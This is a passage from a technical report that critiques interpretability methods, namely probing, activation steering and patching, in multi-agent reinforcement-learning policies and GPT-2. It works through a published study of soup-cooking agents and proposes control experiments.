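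The experimenter can also measure how fast an edit should fade by replacing a bold partner with a cautious one. This leaves the agent in much the same position as editing its memory to "bold" while its partner is cautious, so the coordinate should drift towards −1 at about the same speed in both cases. If an edit along $v$ alone fades much faster, the network probably stores the trait in other directions as well and restores it from them.

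An agent that steps back also changes what it observes next. To measure fading alone, the experimenter should replay the unedited game's observations to both the edited and the unedited network. Measuring reward requires letting the games diverge.

### A gridworld edit with little effect

Cao attempted a steering test on a multi-agent policy in the 2026 blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*. Two agents cross a small grid through three corridors to reach separate goals, and they lose reward if they collide. Neither sees the other's goal. A linear probe on one agent's memory predicted the partner's corridor with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.344 at the start, close to the chance level of about a third, and 0.903 by step five. The corridor is a goal for only one episode, so even a successful intervention would not have been evidence of a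 trait.

Cao then scaled the probe's weights to the length of the memory vector and added them during a live game. The action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but the agent's longer course of play did not change. The post measures the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities before and after the edit. Any change makes this divergence positive, so it is informative only when compared with a control. The divergence was larger than that from a random vector for only one of the three corridors, the right-hand one, where it was 1.35 times as large. For small edits, the divergence grows with the square of the change in action scores, so the scores changed only about 1.16 times as much as they did with the random vector.

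Cao's explanation is that the probe found a direction other than the one the policy uses. The two-unit example shows how this can happen, but there are other possible explanations. The edit was as long as the memory vector, so it may have pushed the network far outside its normal range. The partner's visible movement may also have affected the policy's actions more by then than anything in memory. The test is therefore weak evidence that the policy does not use its partner's goal.

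Both agents also share one set of weights, which the post raises as a concern. Sharing weights cannot by itself put the partner's goal into memory, because the weights stay the same across episodes while the goals change.

In a second test, on Overcooked agents that were already trained, adding the direction for "dish" to the activations lowered the team's score by 20 points. Cao could not determine why. The post does not compare this with a random edit of the same size, so the score could have dropped because the edit disrupted the policy, whatever its direction.

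### Activations the network never produces

An edited vector can have an effect because the network has never encountered anything like it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers, checks for this with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of normal activations. The library flags vectors with $D$ above 2 by default. That threshold is far too low for the tag agent, because ordinary vectors in 128 dimensions lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{128} = 11.3$ if they are roughly normally distributed. A better threshold comes from unedited recordings that played no part in estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

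In the 128-unit example, a random edit of length 2 raises the typical distance from 11.3 to about 18, while moving the trait coordinate from −1 to +1 leaves it at 11.3. The distance does not detect the empty gap at 0, because 0 is the mean, but a histogram of the coordinate shows it.

*reward-lens* calls a flagged edit "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two inputs, and harmless otherwise. The label is only a warning, because an unusual vector can also have a large effect through the network's normal mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites evidence that unusual activations are common across several kinds of intervention and are sometimes harmless. It also cites a finding that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and substituted activations, so there is good reason to choose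 closely matched donors.

### Directions that carry several variables

An edit can keep the activations within their normal range and still change the wrong variable. Suppose the coordinate for the agent's position averages +3 with bold partners and −3 with cautious ones, while the coordinate for the partner's boldness averages +1 and −1. The difference between the average vectors is then 6 in position and 2 in boldness. Adding this difference to the activations would change the policy's play even if the policy uses position and ignores boldness.

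Computing the averages at matched positions removes the problem. To check this, the experimenter can run probes for position, role and time on the vectors before and after the edit, and the probe outputs should stay the same.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues found a subtler failure, which they illustrate with a network of three units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

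$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output. The third varies with the input and affects the output.

Transplanting the coordinate along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 adds 2 to each of the first two units, giving $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The edit used the variation in a disconnected unit to activate a dormant one, although it appears to have changed the network's record of its input.

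In tag, the equivalent would be a unit that records the partner's type without affecting play, together with a normally inactive unit that would trigger a retreat if activated. Editing both together could make the agent treat a cautious partner as bold, even though the policy doesn't normally use the partner's type.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands something over, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. They used an optimiser to find a direction for the order of the names, and patched it between sentences with opposite orders. They did this in one intermediate layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

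| What they replaced | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole intermediate layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that the next weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that later weights read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

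A reduction above 100% means that the model's output favored the wrong name on average after the change. Replacing one direction in the intermediate layer removed nearly half of the preference for the correct name, even though replacing the whole layer did not weaken it at all. Removing the part of the direction that the next weights ignore eliminated most of that effect. For the direction in the residual stream, nearly all of the effect remained after the same removal.

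Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine representation can extend into directions that have no effect through the later weights, because activations vary along those directions as the inputs change. They apply the same test to the third unit of the small network, which determines the output. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a genuine direction fails the test.

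The figure of 1.8 holds only if the vector keeps its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5, but so does rescaling the corresponding part of the dormant-pathway direction. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this small network.

Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% of flipped predictions as a failure to find any relevant structure in the intermediate layer. They point out that if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference halves but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components that each had an effect of this size would together be enough to change the answer. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues flipped about 70% of predictions.

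The tag agent is probably less exposed to this failure than GPT-2's intermediate layer. That layer maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect. The agent's 128 memory units feed back into 128 units, so a direction with no effect at all is unlikely, though some may have almost none. If an edit along $v$ changes the agent's play but a matched transplant of the whole vector does not, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation. Wu and colleagues also insist on testing a fitted direction on examples not used to fit it.

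### Swapping labels instead of activations

Some tests described as swaps leave the network unchanged. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), Harrasse, Lan and colleagues recorded language models' activations once per sentence of reasoning and fitted a statistical model to them. In the fitted model, the activations move between several hidden states, each with its own linear rule for predicting the next activations. Their "state-swap ablation" shuffled which rule went with which state in the fitted model, and its predictions got worse.

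This shows that the rules differ, but not whether the language model uses the states. A drop is also nearly guaranteed on the fitting data, because each rule was chosen to fit the steps assigned to its own state.

In a separate experiment, Harrasse and colleagues changed a base model's activations every 20 tokens, pushing the model towards the transitions typical of a version trained for reasoning. The steered model solved 22% to 60% of the problems within eight attempts, but the base model's score of zero comes from how they selected the problems, since they used only those it had failed in all eight attempts. For example, if the base model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 34% chance of solving the problem in eight new attempts. A fairer comparison would include new attempts without steering and others with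 a random push of equal size.

### Policies built around named concepts

Researchers do not need to search for a direction if the policy is designed with an explicit place for each variable. In *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2022) train "concept bottleneck policies", which choose each action from a set of concepts that people can understand. A researcher can then overwrite a concept and see how play changes. For example, if overwriting what an agent represents about its teammate makes no difference, the agent is probably not coordinating with that teammate.

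Grupen and colleagues report that these interventions reliably detected learned coordination, including in games that don't require it. They also found evidence that the interventions can expose "lazy" agents that leave the work to others. Their policies performed as well as standard ones. Poupart and colleagues are more sceptical of interpretable designs in general, and argue that the rigidity of these designs often reduces performance and makes them miss emergent behaviour.

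To support a claim about a trait such as boldness, the designer would have to include it among the concepts in advance. A successful intervention would then show that this policy uses boldness when designed to represent it. An ordinary policy trained on the same game might never represent boldness.

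## A published claim checked step by step

In their soup-cooking study (NeurIPS 2025), Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents trained only on the game's reward develop structured representations of their partners' abilities, and that this depends on whether the agents can influence what a partner does. They combine probes, projections, comparison agents and a mid-game switch of partner, which makes this one of the better tested claims about a partner trait in an ordinary recurrent policy.

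### The kitchen and the partners

Two cooks share a kitchen of at most five by five squares and receive the same reward. Task 1 is putting ingredients into a pot. Task 2 is serving: picking up a bowl, ladling soup into it and delivering it. The agent under study, a recurrent network with 128 units, has the usual moves plus an action that sets which task its partner works on.

All partners use the same two pre-trained networks, one for each task. They differ only in two cooldowns, $v_1$ for task 1 and $v_2$ for task 2. A cooldown is the number of timesteps between a partner's actions on that task. A partner with cooldowns (2, 8) is quick with ingredients and slow at serving. During training, the researchers drew each cooldown at random from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. For testing they used 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10.

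The agent's own cooldown was always 2. When the researchers made the agent faster, it learned a policy that didn't depend on the partner, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn at all. They therefore chose a setting in which knowing the partner helps the agent. This choice is reasonable for showing that partner modelling can emerge, but it doesn't show how often it would emerge in other games.

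Each of the three comparison agents lacks one thing. One has no memory, one trained with a single unchanging partner, and one trained with the full range of partners but couldn't choose their task. For each kitchen layout, the researchers trained from five random seeds and kept the run with the highest reward. The results for a layout thus describe one selected network. (The appendix lists the selected runs, but none for the agent without influence.)

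### What the researchers found

The full agent delivered more soup than either the agent without memory or the single-partner agent. Its partners also spent more of their time on whichever task they were faster at.

To study memory, Mon-Williams and colleagues paired the full agent, the single-partner agent and the agent without influence with 46 partners in five layouts. They recorded 20 episodes per combination, or 4,600 for each kind of agent. They averaged the memory vector over the last 50 steps of each episode, projected the averages with UMAP and coloured them by $v_1 - v_2$. The full agent's plot had the most structure, and the plot for the agent without influence had the least.

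The settings were sensible. The researchers used a minimum distance of 1.0 and set the number of neighbours according to the number of points. These choices bring out the overall arrangement and avoid the small neighbour counts that *UMAP* warns about. Each episode contributes only one point, so a single episode can't form an island.

The probes were linear classifiers, one for each task's cooldown. Their input was the memory vector averaged over all steps up to time $t$, and the researchers trained new probes for each $t$. Accuracy started at chance level and rose for all three kinds of agent. It was highest for the full agent and lowest for the agent without influence.

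For the switch at step 300, the researchers used a separate agent that was trained with switches at random steps between 180 and 420, and tested it in three layouts. The first partner was quick with ingredients and the second was quick at serving. The rate of soup delivery recovered after the switch, and the agent moved its partner from mostly task 1 to mostly task 2. In a UMAP plot, averages from before the switch lay roughly among those from games with only the first kind of partner, and averages from after the switch lay among those from games with only the second kind.

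The rest of this assessment is the report's own, since the paper doesn't discuss the rival explanations below. Its appendix gives useful detail, but the paper reports no tests of a probe on new speed combinations or on an untrained network, and no experiment that changes an agent's memory during play.

### New to the agent, but not to the probe

There is good evidence that the partner's speeds are readable. Predictions start at chance, which is important because it shows that nothing in the first observation, including the starting positions, identified the partner. Random vectors are a weak baseline for the later steps. The single-partner agent is a much better one because it played the same game with the same partners, and the full agent's memory still revealed more about their speeds.

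The memory may hold something simpler than two speeds, though. To choose a task for its partner, the agent mainly needs to know which one the partner does better. The five test cooldowns allow 25 combinations. Someone who knew only the difference $v_1 - v_2$ could name $v_1$ correctly for 17 of them, or 68%, compared with 20% by guessing. Probes for each speed could therefore be accurate even if the memory recorded only the difference. The UMAP colours don't rule this out either, since partners with cooldowns (0, 0) and (10, 10) get the same colour.

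Stability is less certain, because the split by episode puts every speed combination in both the training and the test data. A probe can therefore pass by fitting the specific combinations in its training data. With only 46 combinations and 128 units, a linear rule can usually fit any set of labels for the combinations' average activations.

The leak is milder here than in the voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, because a person has many recognisable features unrelated to the diagnosis, while these partners differ only in their speeds. The probe might still learn 46 separate signatures instead of one consistent encoding of speed. For example, cooldowns of (2, 8) might leave finished soup in the pot and (8, 2) might leave the pot half empty, and the probe could memorise which situation goes with which cooldowns.

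The existing recordings are enough to check this. The experimenter would leave out all 20 episodes of (2, 8) and train on other combinations that include a 2 for task 1 or an 8 for task 2. If speed is recorded consistently, it should still be readable from the episodes left out. As a second check, the experimenter could keep the original split and shuffle the labels among the 46 combinations as a control.

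The paper's evidence on unseen partners is about how well the agent plays with them. It describes 24 test partners as new to the agent, although cooldowns of 2 and 3 occurred in both training and testing. If the 24 come from the 25 possible test combinations, at least three of them use only those two cooldowns, and the agent could have met them in training. Most were still new, and cooldowns of 0 and 10 lie outside the training range. The agent evidently copes with new speeds, but the results don't show whether it copes with partners who cook differently, because every partner uses the same two networks.

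### Speeds or kitchen events

The third claim, that circumstances don't explain the reading, has the least support. The agent's memory might record only the state of the kitchen, which a fast partner changes differently from a slow one.

Averaging makes this hard to detect. Suppose one unit of the memory vector is 1 when finished soup is waiting in the pot and 0 otherwise, and nothing else in the vector depends on the partner. Soup is waiting in 20% of steps with a fast server and in 50% with a slow one. The best guess about the server is right 65% of the time from a single step, 85% of the time from an average over 10 independent moments, and almost always from an average over 100. The probe's accuracy rises throughout the episode because the researcher's average accumulates evidence, even though the network accumulates none.

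The study's probes received averages of this kind, so their rising accuracy doesn't show that the agent gradually learns about its partner. Probing the memory vector at a single step, with the number of soups delivered and the contents of the pot held equal, would be much more informative.

The agent's own decisions are a second possible source. The full agent usually assigns a partner to the task it is faster at, so a memory vector that recorded only the partner's current task would still separate the partners by speed difference. The single-partner agent assigns tasks less well, so its picture would have less structure. The agent without influence cannot affect its partner's task, so its picture would have the least. The researchers found this same order, which could arise from a transient state.

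The same two explanations could account for the movement after the switch. When a partner who is slow with ingredients takes over, different things happen in the kitchen and the agent gives different orders, so the averages would move even if the memory held no lasting record of the partner. The games without a switch are a valuable control because they show where the memory settles with each kind of partner, but they don't identify which aspect of those games the memory reflects.

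### Why the agent without influence reveals least

The single-partner agent never had to tell partners apart during training. Even so, its memory revealed more about partners' speeds than the memory of the agent without influence, which had trained with many partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues call this striking and take it as evidence that the power to assign tasks creates the pressure to model a partner.

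Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, offer some support for this view. They trained recurrent networks to estimate the future reward of each action in single-agent problems such as mazes, where the agent can't observe the full state. At intervals during training, they estimated how much information the networks' memory vectors held about the belief, which is the probability of each possible state given the agent's past observations and actions. The vectors gained information about variables that matter for choosing actions and lost information about irrelevant ones.

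If the soup agents behave similarly, training may have removed much of the information about the partner's speed from the memory of the agent without influence. The single-partner agent trained with only one pair of speeds, so nothing in its training rewarded filtering out differences between partners. When it later met new partners, those differences could pass straight into its memory. The argument has a gap, however, because even an agent that can't give orders should fetch more onions itself if its partner is slow to fetch them.

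A simpler explanation is that the agent without influence had less evidence about its partner's abilities. According to the appendix, the partner changed task once, "halfway through training", so that the agent could learn about both abilities. That purpose only makes sense if the change came halfway through each 400-step episode. For the first 200 steps, the agent has seen its partner do only one task, so even a perfect memory couldn't contain the other speed. If the probes read one speed perfectly and the other no better than the baseline, their mean accuracy would be halfway between perfect and baseline.

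The UMAP plot puts this agent at a further disadvantage because it uses steps 351 to 400, by which time the partner has not touched its first task for at least 150 steps. The other two agents can move their partners back and forth between tasks, so they may have seen them on both much more recently. The comparison therefore mixes the value of knowing the partner with the opportunity to observe it.

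The title's phrase "only when it matters" is too strong as a claim about when traits can be read from activations, because accuracy rose during the episode even for the agent without influence. The paper's discussion is more careful and describes the representations as significantly weakened.

### How much memory good play requires

The behavioural results suggest that the policy uses information about its partner. The agent gives partners suitable work and changes its orders after a switch, and an agent without memory does worse. But a very short memory might be enough to produce these results.

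An agent could leave its partner on a task while the partner makes progress, and change the task after five steps without any. A partner with cooldowns (2, 8) rarely pauses for five steps on ingredients, so the agent would leave it there. On serving, the partner would soon pause for that long, and the agent would send it back to ingredients. After a switch to a partner with cooldowns (8, 2), the same rule would move the new partner to serving and keep it there. This agent would assign tasks well, recover from the switch and outperform an agent without memory, although it never remembers more than the last five steps.

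Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, tested for this directly. Their agents sense only their own movement, and have to reach a given point in a house they have never visited. They succeeded in 95.1% of episodes. To find out how far back the memory reaches, the researchers recomputed it at every step from the last $k$ observations alone, starting from a blank memory:

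$$h_{t-k} = 0, \qquad h_i = f(h_{i-1}, o_i) \quad \text{for } i = t-k+1, \dots, t$$

With $k = 1$, the agents almost never reached the goal, and their performance improved until $k$ was about 1,000. In the kitchen, an agent with the five-step rule would do as well at $k = 10$ as with its full memory. An agent that relies on a lasting record of its partner should need to see several of the partner's actions on each task, which takes longer.

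### The blind cooks

Inspired by the navigation study, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained blind cooks, which observe only their own position, their direction and what they are holding. In this experiment the partner handles only the ingredients, and partners differ in how often they act randomly. The six test partners acted randomly 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% and 100% of the time. The scores given earlier (9.43 soups with varied training partners, 5.8 with a single one and 1.08 without memory) are averages over five layouts, with ten seeds for each partner.

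A blind agent can learn about its partner indirectly. If it takes a bowl to the pot and comes away without soup, the partner has probably not done its job. The paper concludes that the blind agents "developed internal representations", but its evidence is the number of soups, and it reports no probes or projections of the agents' memory.

The averages would also fit agents that don't adapt. An agent that always cooks alone could deliver 9.43 soups with every partner. An agent that relies on its partner for onions might deliver 11 with the three competent partners and 0.6 with the three erratic ones, an average of 5.8. In that case, training with unreliable partners would have taught the first agent to cook alone. The results would support partner modelling only if the agent behaved differently with the two groups, for example by fetching more onions itself when the partner is erratic. The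 appendix states this difference as a hypothesis.

Wijmans and colleagues did examine memory itself. A linear classifier applied to the memory vector detected with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last action had led to a collision, although the agent had no collision sensor. They also took the memory of a blind agent that had completed a route and transplanted it into a second blind agent. The second agent travelled the same route much better than without the transplant, and it skipped detours that the first had made.

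### Three experiments that would separate the explanations

Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a similar transplant as future work. They would start an agent with the final memory vector of an earlier game and test whether it adapts faster to the same partner than an agent with a blank memory. Any gain could come from anything useful in that memory, such as the kitchen's layout, so the comparison also needs an agent given a memory from a game with a different partner.

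**The same scene after different partners.** The experimenter stops games with different partners at step 200, using only games with the same number of soups delivered. Each copy of the agent keeps its memory and then receives the same sequence of 20 observations. The sequence should reveal little about the partner's speed. For example, the pots could be full, leaving a partner assigned to ingredients with nothing to do. The experimenter then applies a probe, fitted on other speed combinations, to the memory vector from the last step only.

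The experimenter feeds identical observation sequences to the full agent's network, the single-partner network, the network without influence and an untrained network. The sequences should come from the games of all three trained agents, so that no trained network receives only unfamiliar observations. Any difference in how well traits can be read from the activations then comes from the networks.

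In a game with a (2, 8) partner, the experimenter replaces the agent's memory with one from a game with an (8, 2) partner, recorded when the kitchen was in nearly the same state and the partner was on the same task. As a control, the agent in a second copy of the game receives a memory from another game with a (2, 8) partner. The experimenter then measures the share of the following steps in which the agent assigns its partner to serving. Copying the whole memory vector avoids a problem Cao had in the three-corridor gridworld, where the direction the probe found may not have been the one the policy used.

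| Experiment | Result if the paper's explanation is right | Result if a rival explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The same scene after different partners | The speeds are still readable after 20 identical observations | If the memory holds only recent events, accuracy falls to what the number of soups alone would give |
| The same recordings for every network | The full agent's network reveals most and the network without influence least | If the agents merely observed different things, the gaps between the trained networks largely close |
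| A transplant between mirrored partners | The agent puts its partner on serving, the slower task, until the partner's behaviour outweighs the transplanted memory | With a short-term rule, the change lasts only a few steps; if the policy ignores the record, the two donors have the same effect |

The code is public, and none of these experiments needs new training if the networks still exist. Running them on all five training runs for each layout, instead of only the best, would show how often this kind of training produces a record of the partner.
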